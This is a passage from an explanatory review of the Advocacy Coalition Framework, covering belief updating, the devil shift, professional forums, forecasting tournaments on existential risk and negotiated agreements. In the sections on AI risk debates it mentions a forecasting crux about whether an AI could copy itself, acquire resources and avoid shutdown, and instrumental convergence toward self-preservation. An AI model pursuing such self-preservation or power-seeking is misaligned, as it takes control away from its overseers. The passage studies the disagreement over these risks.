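where *b<sub>i</sub>* is the belief, *b<sub>j</sub>* is another belief linked to it, and *ω<sub>ij</sub>* is the strength of the link. Take an invented case. Someone leans against the view that modified food is safe (−0.5) but thinks that most scientists consider it safe (0.8), and the two beliefs have a positive link of 0.3. The dissonance is −0.3 × −0.5 × 0.8, or 0.12. Switching to a mild belief in safety (0.5) would bring it down to −0.12.

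In the model, a belief is more likely to change when the change would reduce dissonance, and attention strengthens this effect. This pattern also appeared in the data, where people with more dissonant beliefs were more likely to change them in a way that reduced the dissonance. But people can reduce dissonance in more than one way. The person in the example could accept that the food is safe or decide that scientists don't think it is. Similarly, when a respected institute contradicts members of a coalition, they can revise their belief about the rule or their opinion of the institute. A secondary belief with few links to others should be easier to revise than one that supports a whole argument.

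The interdependence of people's beliefs rose most sharply between the first and second surveys, before anyone had read the safety material. Dalege and van der Does attribute this rise to the attention people pay to their beliefs when filling in a questionnaire. Researchers who survey coalition members repeatedly may therefore be making the beliefs they want to measure more interdependent.

### The Yucca Mountain test

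Nowlin (2021) demonstrated the updating model with American public opinion on Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste storage site in Nevada. Nowlin's earlier paper, *Partisanship, Information, and Public Opinion About Yucca Mountain* (2015), applied the same idea to a March 2002 telephone survey of 1,000 US adults, taken when the president and Congress were deciding whether to approve the site. The paper examined the "knowledge deficit" model, the view that the public disagrees with scientists because it lacks information.

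Interviewers asked people whether they supported the store, presented three favourable and three unfavourable facts, and then asked about support again. After each fact, respondents said whether it made them more likely to support or oppose the store, and Nowlin coded their answers from −2 to 2. The risk of groundwater contamination had by far the strongest effect, averaging −1.15. The favourable facts, such as the dry climate and the advantages of a single site, averaged about 0.5.

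| | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted support before the facts | 16% | 34% |
| Average weight given to the facts (−2 to 2) | −0.38 | 0.22 |
| Predicted support after the facts | 40% | 63% |

Support rose in both parties, but whether they polarised depends on the scale. The gap between them grew from about 18 percentage points to 24. The odds of support, however, rose about 3.4-fold in both parties, so by that measure they moved equally far. Many disputes about whether evidence divides people could depend on which scale is used.

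Support rose even though respondents reported, on average, that the facts made them slightly more opposed. This is probably because Nowlin grouped with the opponents the roughly 52 percent who at first said they did not know enough to answer. Support could then rise as these people formed an opinion, even if outright opposition rose too. The study had no control group, as Nowlin notes, so some of the change may have come from asking people twice. The weights also do not quite match trust as used in the Bayesian model, because respondents' reports of how a fact affected them reflect both how far they believed it and what they thought it implied.

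The survey therefore mostly shows how people with weak opinions respond to a short list of facts, whereas coalition members start with strong opinions. Nowlin expected people who care intensely about the issue to give more weight to their existing opposition and view the facts more negatively, and thought resistance would be much stronger still in a state that might have to host the waste.

### Does unwelcome evidence backfire?

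The founders based much of their account of filtering on an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about two studies, one appearing to show that the penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Lord, Ross and Lepper varied which research method went with which result, so that a preference for one method could not explain the results. Both groups found the study that supported their own view more convincing, which psychologists call biased assimilation, and reported afterwards that they held their original position more strongly.

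If people generally respond this way, giving both sides more evidence should make them disagree more. But Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students to report how their views had changed, and a student who had just criticised the other side's evidence may have felt more committed without having changed their view. Every student also read both studies, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of either one.

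Alexander Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* draws on a large set of survey experiments that randomly assigned whether people received information. People on opposite sides of an issue usually moved towards the information, and by similar, mostly small, amounts. Coppock accepts that people dislike evidence against their side and rate it poorly, but finds that their opinions still move towards it. On this account, Lord, Ross and Lepper correctly described how people judge evidence but were wrong about how it affects their opinions.

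According to the Living Library's summary of *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, people who strongly believed in human-caused warming changed their estimates of future warming far more when the news was worse than they expected than when it was better. Doubters changed their estimates more when the news was better than they expected.

Differences of this kind can push people further apart even if no single piece of evidence backfires. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two rivals expect a rule to cost 6 and 4 units, and then read two studies that estimate the cost at 8 and 2. Each belief and estimate has a precision of 4. Each rival fully trusts the study closer to his or her own view and gives the other a quarter of that trust. Taken alone, the high estimate would raise both rivals' expectations and the low one would lower them, as Coppock would expect. But after reading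 both studies, the rivals end at about 6.4 and 3.6, so the gap between them grows from 2 to 2.9. If they had fully trusted both studies, they would have ended at about 5.3 and 4.7.

So the disagreement is largely about how much people differ in their trust of the same evidence. Coppock's results suggest that political groups trust it about equally, at least when ordinary people read what a researcher gives them. Members of a coalition choose much of their own reading, get it from allies, and may know who funded it. They may therefore weigh evidence more unequally than people in a survey experiment do, though this doesn't prove that evidence backfires on them.

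### Experiments on policymakers

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to run an experiment with roughly 400 participants, including policymakers, practitioners and researchers. Participants estimated the effects of development programs, saw the results of academic evaluations, and then gave new estimates. The policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than the others, although they reported knowing less about the programs.

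Participants changed their beliefs more when results were better than expected than when they were worse. They also paid little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is. Vivalt treats this as a separate bias in *Variance neglect*. The trade association's analyst, for example, expected a cost of 8 with a precision of 4. If the analyst fully trusts a new estimate of 2, the expected cost should move to 6.8 if the estimate's precision is 1, and to 3.2 if it is 16. Someone who ignores this difference in precision will overreact to weak studies and underreact to strong ones. This differs from bias towards one's own side, and could lead people to underuse good evidence even where coalitions aren't in conflict.

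*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results from two experiments involving 2,150 municipalities, run with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and updated their beliefs when they heard the findings. In the other, telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, a simple way to collect more tax, made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Hjort and colleagues conclude that a lack of information may help explain why governments fail to adopt policies that work.

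Martin Baekgaard and colleagues tested 954 Danish politicians on a more divisive subject, whether public or private organisations provide better services. The politicians read simple figures on how providers had performed and interpreted them in line with their existing attitudes. These attitudes influenced their interpretations more when they had more evidence, although Baekgaard and colleagues had expected additional evidence to weaken the bias.

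Brazilian mayors and Danish politicians may have responded differently to evidence because of the subject, rather than because they think very differently. A reminder letter is cheap and has no obvious opponents, while the left and right have long disagreed about private provision of public services. Both experiments dealt with narrow facts that many scholars would call secondary, but the Danish facts bore on a broader commitment, which would explain why the Danish politicians were more resistant to evidence about them.

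Training and professional norms do not stop prior beliefs from influencing how people evaluate data. In *The Biases of Policymakers*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found this influence among staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid department who were given hypothetical decisions to make. In a further experiment, they found that deliberation might reduce some of the professionals' biases. The participants were colleagues, though, and discussion between members of rival coalitions is a harder test.

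### What people use expertise for

An official may cite a study without having learned anything from it. Weible distinguishes three uses of expert information. In instrumental use, decision-makers commission or consult research on a problem and follow the findings. In political use, they select or distort research to justify a decision already made, rally allies, or attack opponents. In learning, research gradually changes what people believe about the causes of a problem or the merits of a solution.

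Instrumental use, political use and learning all go on at once in any subsystem, and a single report can serve all three. The economists' estimate of 2 units might help a regulator set a fee, give an environmental group a line for its press releases, and slowly lower what industry analysts expect the rule to cost. Instrumental use is the easiest to observe, because researchers can compare the decision with the research that preceded it. Learning is much harder to trace to a particular source, so a study of citations or official decisions will tend to miss much of it and may mistake political use for learning.

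Weible expects the balance between these uses to depend on the level of conflict. In an adversarial subsystem, where rival coalitions have incompatible beliefs and compete for authority, he expects the most political and the least instrumental use. People there want to defeat their opponents, and uncertainty in the evidence lets them interpret it their own way. In a unitary subsystem, which a single coalition dominates, officials follow the science as long as it supports the status quo. Instrumental use should be highest in collaborative subsystems, where conflict is moderate and opponents work together. Learning between coalitions is also most likely there. Weible derived these propositions from earlier research, so they still need testing.

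A coalition that has used the authority of experts for political ends will find it awkward to dismiss the same experts when they change their advice. Scientists helped give nuclear power a positive image after the Second World War, when the American industry had almost twenty years of stable policy. In the 1960s, scientists also leaked safety concerns that damaged that image and contributed to major changes in the industry in the 1970s.

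### Why measurable problems should allow more learning

The founders expected more learning between coalitions on problems with accepted data and theory than on problems where these are subjective or missing. Jenkins-Smith called this analytical tractability. For example, if both sides accept a way of measuring the sediment in a lake, someone who predicted that a building rule would reduce it may have to admit an error if the measurements show no reduction. Good measurement makes the evidence more precise, and opponents have fewer excuses to distrust it when they have agreed on the method.

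Weible shifted the focus from the problem to the experts, since a problem may look intractable only because nobody has developed good methods for studying it. He asks whether the experts in a subsystem share theories and methods, which he calls analytic compatibility. Researchers can estimate this by comparing experts' disciplines, though Weible warns against reducing people to their training. The shift matters in practice because opponents may be able to agree on a method even if they cannot simplify the problem.

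Even excellent data may not settle a dispute. *To bridge the divide between evidence and policy* distinguishes uncertainty, which more evidence can reduce, from ambiguity, which arises when people can understand the same problem in several ways. Officials could know exactly what a rule would cost and still have to decide whether to treat the problem as one of business costs, public health or fairness. Policymakers draw on their beliefs to deal with ambiguity, so coalitions differ most over the parts of a dispute that evidence cannot resolve.

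A more basic problem is that even a decade without a rare disaster barely helps to distinguish between very different estimates of its risk. Suppose one coalition thinks that a type of laboratory has a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophic accident each year, while its opponents think the chance is 1 in 10,000. Ten years then pass without an accident. The chance of this was about 90 percent if the first coalition is right, and about 99.9 percent if its opponents are. An observer who had thought the two views equally likely, and who trusted the safety record completely, should now give the more pessimistic view a probability of about 47.5 percent, down from 50.

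## When opposing coalitions learn from each other

Rival coalitions can read the same studies for years without persuading each other. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith still expected some learning across coalitions and tried to specify the conditions for it. The two most studied are a moderate level of conflict and a forum where experts from both sides meet as professionals. According to Weible and Nohrstedt, a 2009 review of the framework's applications found mixed results for both.

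### Why moderate conflict should help

When the stakes seem low, people have more pressing things to do than study their opponents' arguments. In a bitter conflict, they may read everything the other side publishes, but only to refute it. A moderate conflict should hold their attention without making it too risky to admit a mistake. A graph of learning against conflict would therefore look like an upside-down U.

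A toy model with invented numbers shows how learning can peak at a moderate level of conflict. Let *c* be the level of conflict, from 0 to 1. Suppose people read a share *c* of their opponents' arguments and consider a share 1 − *c* of those fairly. They then read and fairly consider *c*(1 − *c*) of all their opponents' arguments. This is 9 percent when *c* is 0.1, 25 percent when it is 0.5, and 9 percent again when it is 0.9. The position of the peak depends entirely on the assumptions. If fair-mindedness fell faster, as (1 − *c*)², learning would peak when *c* is one third.

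The framework's founders did not say at what level of conflict learning peaks. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a researcher who finds no learning can always conclude that there was too little conflict or too much. A proper test would measure conflict separately from learning and compare similar subsystems at three or more levels of conflict. Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed findings about learning between coalitions, but no estimate of how learning varies with conflict.

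The founders also restricted the hypothesis to disputes in which both coalitions have the technical resources for an informed debate and the beliefs at stake are secondary for at least one side. For example, how to measure pipeline leaks might be a detail to a pipeline company but central to a campaign group's case that pipelines are unsafe. The company could then concede the point without giving up much. If the disputed belief is central for both coalitions, the founders do not expect much learning at any level of conflict.

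### How the devil shift weakens an opponent's evidence

Conflict also distorts people's view of their opponents. Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin (1987), in *The Devil Shift*, gave that name to the tendency to exaggerate opponents' power and malice. Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt (2020), in *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents*, trace the two exaggerations to different causes. People remember defeats longer than victories, so they come to think that the other side always wins. They also find it hard to think well of both themselves and their opponents, so they exaggerate how far apart the two sides are and question the other side's motives.

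Evidence is less informative to people who mistrust the motives of its source. Suppose a resident thinks a waste site is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the site's operator publishes a study concluding that it is safe. An honest study would reach this conclusion 80 percent of the time if the site is safe and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. A resident who trusts the operator should be 80 percent sure that the site is safe. A neighbour who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the operator would have declared the site safe whatever it found should be only 60 percent sure.

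In the same example, a company study that finds the site *unsafe* should convince the neighbour as much as the trusting resident, because a company trying only to reassure people would not have published it. An opponent's admission can therefore persuade people even when that opponent's arguments do not. But if the devil shift has made them suspicious enough, they may take the admission for a trick.

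Research on the devil shift has found better evidence that people exaggerate their opponents' malice than that they exaggerate their opponents' power. Nilsson and colleagues report that the original study, on land use policy in the United States, supported the claim that people mistrust their opponents' motives but only partly supported the claim about power. Leong confirmed both claims in a 2015 study of Indonesian water policy. *Dealing with bad guys* (Fischer, Ingold and colleagues, 2015) analysed nine Swiss policy processes and again found less evidence for the claim about power. Interest groups, political parties and powerful actors were more prone to the devil shift than state actors and those with little power. It was also stronger in disputes over socio-economic issues.

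Psychologists have found a similar exaggeration outside policy subsystems. In the two studies in *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, one on abortion and one on politics more generally, partisans overestimated how much they disagreed with their adversaries. They perceived more disagreement over the values central to their own ideology than over those central to the other side's. If the same holds in environmental disputes, conservationists would mainly underestimate how much developers care about nature, and would judge developers' views on jobs more accurately.

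The power half is hard to measure because nobody knows how much power a coalition really has. Nilsson and colleagues compared the power that a coalition's members attributed to themselves with the power that their opponents attributed to them. If the opponents' rating is higher, the opponents may be exaggerating, or the members may be underrating themselves. Campaigners have some reason to underrate themselves, since a group that presents itself as the underdog can appeal for help more easily.

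Nilsson and colleagues studied Swedish policy on bears, wolverines, lynx, wolves and golden eagles. Since 2009, regional committees of politicians and interest group representatives have made some of the decisions about these animals. In surveys conducted between 2013 and 2017, taking part in the committees did not reduce the devil shift, even though Sweden's long tradition of consultation seemed to provide good conditions for reducing hostility. The committees had existed for about four years by the first survey, so the surveys could have missed an early improvement. The results still count against the idea that opponents will come to see each other more accurately simply by continuing to meet.

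### Loyalty before belief

The framework assumes that people join a coalition because they share its beliefs. If they join for other reasons, they may stay loyal to it and suspicious of its opponents even after evidence changes their beliefs.

The 2026 article *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* suggests that an emotional attachment can bring policymakers into a coalition before they share its beliefs. Others promote a coalition's aims without any such attachment, and some stay outside the coalitions and rely on expertise, evidence or a sense of duty. A legislator whose district has suffered a chemical accident, say, might side with the victims first and only later adopt their allies' views on regulation. A study that refuted one of those views would not affect the legislator's original reason for joining. The article also introduces "affective brokerage", the idea that brokers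 may have to deal with emotions as well as interests and facts. It suggests ways to measure both expressed and felt emotions, but its argument is conceptual and it does not test whether attachment comes before shared beliefs.

In the Swedish surveys, Nilsson and colleagues sorted people into coalitions in two ways, by their beliefs and by the interest group they identified with. The devil shift was stronger between the belief groups than between the identity groups, which suggests that group identity is not the main source of hostility. But people can identify with hunters or conservationists without having strong feelings about them, so this result doesn't rule out the emotional explanation.

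### What a professional forum needs

The founders placed more hope in professional forums, where experts from rival coalitions debate under shared professional norms. A forum has to be prestigious enough that experts from each coalition feel compelled to attend. Otherwise a coalition that expects to lose the argument can stay away.

Shared norms give experts a reason to avoid bad arguments. Ignoring an inconvenient study may win a toxicologist applause at a rally, but it can damage their reputation among other toxicologists, including some who work for the same side. For this to work, both sides need their own experts, because a coalition that cannot check its opponents' calculations has good reason to reject them.

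Jenkins-Smith also distinguished forums that anyone may join from closed ones. People can probably concede a point more easily in a closed forum, where no donors or journalists are watching, but outsiders may also doubt the result more. The founders expected more learning about natural systems, such as lakes, than about social ones. This was partly because controlled experiments are easier and partly because natural systems don't behave strategically, as a company might by changing its plans in response to a forecast.

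The Swedish committees met the prestige condition, but Nilsson and colleagues had no information about the norms governing the committees' discussions, and the members were politicians and interest group representatives rather than scientists. The persistence of the devil shift there is therefore better evidence about collaborative committees in general than about forums governed by professional norms.

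### Lake Tahoe in 1984 and 2001

Lake Tahoe provides a longer test, because policymaking there moved from open hostility to collaboration. *Coalitions, Science, and Belief Change* (Weible and Sabatier, 2009) compared questionnaires that participants in water quality policy answered in 1984, during the adversarial period, and in 2001, after collaboration had begun. It examined whether rival coalitions' beliefs about water quality problems and proposals had converged, and whether people now based their support for proposals more on empirical beliefs, grounded in science, and less on normative ones.

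The coalitions converged on some beliefs, but participants in 2001 were no more likely than those in 1984 to rely on empirical beliefs when deciding which proposals to support. Advocates of collaboration often say that it works by helping opponents establish the facts together. If so, one would expect participants to rely more on empirical beliefs as they converged. They may still have accepted better science without giving it more weight. They may also have converged because they came to trust one another or reached a settlement, or because different people answered the second survey.

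The comparison supports at most half of the upside-down U. If conflict at the lake fell from high to moderate, the convergence fits the idea that too much conflict prevents learning, but it doesn't show whether learning would fall again if conflict faded further. The comparison also covers only one lake at two dates, so the effect of collaboration is hard to separate from everything else that changed in those 17 years.

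### A tournament on existential risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment with some features of a professional forum. It recruited specialists in global dangers, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, along with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate near-term predictions. Neither group was an advocacy coalition, since they were there to forecast and had no shared campaign to defend. If evidence and argument can easily resolve disagreements about catastrophic risk, these groups should have been more likely than lobbyists to reach agreement.

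The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted from June to October and involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and refined their forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. They could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so for questions beyond 2030 they rewarded participants for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

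The two groups still disagreed at the end. These are their median forecasts for the period up to 2100, where the AI rows show only the experts on AI:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause (over 10 percent of people die within five years) | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
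| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this would be puzzling if the participants had been carefully updating on every clue, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when no outcome would soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

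The worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run. This appears to be the opposite of the devil shift, in which people think their opponents disagree with them more than they do. Perhaps the tournament was civil enough to prevent it. These participants may also have spent most of their time outside the tournament with people who shared their worry.

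The lack of movement may have more ordinary explanations. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, and couldn't get sceptics to look closely enough at recent progress to understand the disagreement. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, another participant recalled waiting over a week for replies, by which time their memory of the details had faded. One commenter pointed out that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

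Much of the disagreement remained when both groups assumed the same future. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can fully substitute for human labour) had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 percent to 6 percent. The experts' figure fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times, but the gap grew from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. So the groups disagreed about what such an AI would do, as well as when it would arrive.

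### Eight weeks of structured debate

The institute responded to some of these criticisms with a smaller project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) studied 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

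The debate ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the organisers paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with a member of the other group and had to summarise the other's view. Moderators led about 35 of these one-hour calls and stepped into the online discussion when it turned combative.

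Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
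| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group moved more, but mostly for reasons that had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their forecasts. Three of them said that after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. Only one cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group as a whole did not clearly move towards its opponents.

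Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked each side for the other's best arguments, the answers largely matched the arguments the other side made. For example, both groups said sceptics argue that extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. Relations were also fairly good. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, while one sceptic and three concerned participants were dissatisfied.

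### What the disputed questions explained

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change participants' estimates of the long-run risk. They chose 33 of about 250 ideas for quick forecasts and a few for longer study. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

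One of the best cruxes was whether a group such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of roughly 5 percent. Economic growth and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them.

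Part of the reason is that people whose forecasts are consistent cannot expect to become more worried on average, because they would then already have reason to be more worried. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent must therefore see at most a 10 percent chance of a finding that would raise their estimate to 1 percent. The more a finding would raise the estimate, the less likely the sceptic must think it is. This limits how much sceptics can expect their estimates to rise, but the estimates could still rise a lot if such a finding appeared.

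The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and actual cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that demonstrations of danger would change their views. An alignment experiment might therefore resolve a doubt for one group without changing the other group's views.

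For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. This may be conformity, though Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a change of mind among trusted peers as a sign of surprising new information. Either way, if all the members of a coalition are waiting for each other to change their minds, its beliefs could stay the same for a long time and then change quickly.

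The two groups agreed more about the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 40 percent, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

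Those dates reflect more general views about how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the observation that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived. They also disagreed about whether humans would manage to control advanced AI, and whether an AI that wanted to kill everyone could do it.

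### How far these results apply to coalitions

The framework would have predicted most of this, because participants were being asked to revise their views on how serious a problem is across a whole subsystem, which is a policy core belief. The two debates therefore provide little evidence about whether a professional forum can change secondary beliefs, such as those about how to test a model before release.

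The forum also lacked accepted data, which the founders thought important. The participants had time, expertise and a polite setting, but no agreed figures on how often advanced AI causes disasters. They also could not agree on how much a theoretical argument should count. Opponents in ordinary scientific disputes can often run an experiment together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked with a rival in this way. About 34 percent said beliefs had changed, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent said it was complicated. They rarely abandoned their original theory, but often better understood when each theory applied.

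The choice of participants also made changes of belief less likely in the second project. Its sceptics had already taken part in the tournament and finished it with estimates below 1 percent. They had heard many of the arguments before, and people who had been easier to persuade would not have qualified. A larger study that recruited people before they had taken sides might find that participants learn more.

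Most AI experts may be closer to the other end of the curve, where people do not pay enough attention to learn. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Yet 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The participants in the eight-week debate knew the argument and remained divided, so explaining it to everyone would probably not end the dispute, but it might change the views of some experts who have never considered it.

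### What has happened to the forecasts since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had expected in 2035 and the experts in 2030. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

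The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat simply predicting that nothing would change.

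These results have not settled who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts and their estimates of long-run risk. Someone who had been badly wrong about mathematics benchmarks could reasonably conclude that AI is advancing faster than expected. But rapid progress on its own was a weak crux in the eight-week debate, and sceptics can accept it and still doubt that a capable AI would want to kill anyone or be able to.

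The institute has also begun a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and published its fifth wave in February 2026. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post summarizing that wave lacked the nuance of the full report on when AI would outperform superforecasters.

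The next large set of tournament questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

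## How bargaining produces agreement without shared beliefs

The participants in the eight-week debate on AI risk could end it still disagreeing because they didn't have to make a decision. Rival coalitions usually face one, such as whether to grant a permit or renew a law. They can settle it by bargaining while each side still thinks the other is wrong. Sabatier and Weible had this kind of settlement in mind when they added negotiated agreement to the framework's paths to policy change.

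### Four reasons for the same announcement

Suppose an association of chemical manufacturers has fought a rule on reporting leaks for ten years, then announces that it will accept the rule. Its staff may have been persuaded that the rule prevents accidents at a reasonable cost. They may still think the rule is a mistake but have conceded because they expect something worse if they hold out. They may have agreed to a trade, accepting the rule in return for faster permits for new plants. Or they may have made only a tactical restatement, praising "responsible reporting" while lobbying for exemptions that would leave little of the rule in force.

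The announcement could be the same in all four cases, so researchers cannot tell the cases apart by coding public statements. They need to know what the staff think in private, how the staff behave while officials draft the details, and what would make the staff change position again.

| | Private view of the rule | Behaviour during drafting | What would reverse the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | It works | Help to make it workable | Evidence that it does not work |
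| Concession | A mistake, but better than the likely alternative | Keep to the agreed terms | Better odds of defeating the rule |
| Trade | A mistake, but worth it for the permits | Keep to the terms and watch for the permits | Failure to deliver the permits |
| Tactical restatement | A mistake | Press for exemptions | Less public attention |

The most useful evidence comes from events, such as elections, that change the political odds without providing new information about leaks. If a friendlier party wins, an association that merely made a concession has a new reason to oppose the rule, but one that has learned that the rule works does not. Confidential surveys before and after the announcement would also help, provided that the same people answer both. Even then, a change in position may reflect both learning and a negotiated deal, and Heikkila and colleagues found signs of both in the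 Colorado dispute over disclosing fracking chemicals.

### The nine conditions for a negotiated agreement

Coalitions rarely bargain seriously while one of them is content with things as they are. They are more likely to do so in a hurting stalemate, when all of them find the status quo unacceptable and none has another venue in which it can win. The term comes from research on mediation, and Sabatier and Weible combined that research with the framework's ideas about professional forums to produce nine conditions for a successful negotiation:

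1. All parties face a hurting stalemate. People who are satisfied with the status quo have little reason to give anything up, so negotiating with them is probably a waste of time.
2. Every significant group of stakeholders takes part, including the "difficult" ones. A group that the organisers leave out can appeal to a court or a legislature and undo the result.
3. A respected neutral person leads the talks, keeps the meetings productive and reminds experts of their professional norms.
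4. Participants decide by consensus, which gives each of them a veto. A dissatisfied party could wreck the agreement later anyway, so it is better to satisfy that party first.
5. Members of different coalitions share the cost of the process. Sabatier and Weible assume that most government agencies belong to a coalition, so money from one agency could look like partisan money.
6. The same representatives attend at least half a dozen meetings over a year or so, and report regularly to the groups that sent them. Otherwise they may agree to terms that those groups will reject.
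7. A substantial part of the dispute concerns facts, such as how serious a problem is or what causes it. Researchers from both sides can resolve some of these questions with time and effort.
8. Participants come to trust their opponents to listen, to look for acceptable compromises and to keep their promises.
9. Other venues are few or unattractive. Negotiators refer to a party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement as its BATNA.

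Researchers have tested little of this. Koebele (2016), in *Using the Advocacy Coalition Framework to Understand Collaborative Policy Processes*, notes that most empirical work on the framework had overlooked the hurting stalemate. There are also nine conditions and few well-documented cases, so it is hard to tell which conditions an agreement needed. Some of the conditions affect one another. According to the research Koebele reviews, opponents build trust more easily when they consider the process fair, expect to keep dealing with each other, and lack other venues for pursuing their goals.

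The requirement that much of the dispute concern facts is odd for a theory of bargaining, since the chemical association could trade leak reports for permits without agreeing with anyone about leaks. Sabatier and Weible included the requirement because they expected negotiation to work partly through learning. They considered disputes such as abortion unsuitable because opponents have virtually no prospect of changing each other's views. An agreement that meets all nine conditions could therefore result as much from persuasion as from bargaining. Ruling out value disputes altogether also seems too strict, since people who disagree about values can still prefer a compromise to a long fight.

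National institutions also affect whether coalitions bargain. Switzerland, Austria and the Netherlands have strong norms of consensus, so a coalition there gains from finding terms that its opponents can accept. In Britain, where a party can control Parliament with well under half the vote, a coalition may do better to wait for its allies to take office.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Two coalitions, A and B, value each outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. A compromise package is worth 50 to A and 48 to B, while the status quo is worth 30 to A and 35 to B. Either could instead take the dispute to another venue, such as a court, where the winner gets 90, the loser gets 10, and each side pays costs of 5. If A's chance of winning is *p*, the court is worth this much to A:

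90*p* + 10(1 − *p*) − 5 = 80*p* + 5

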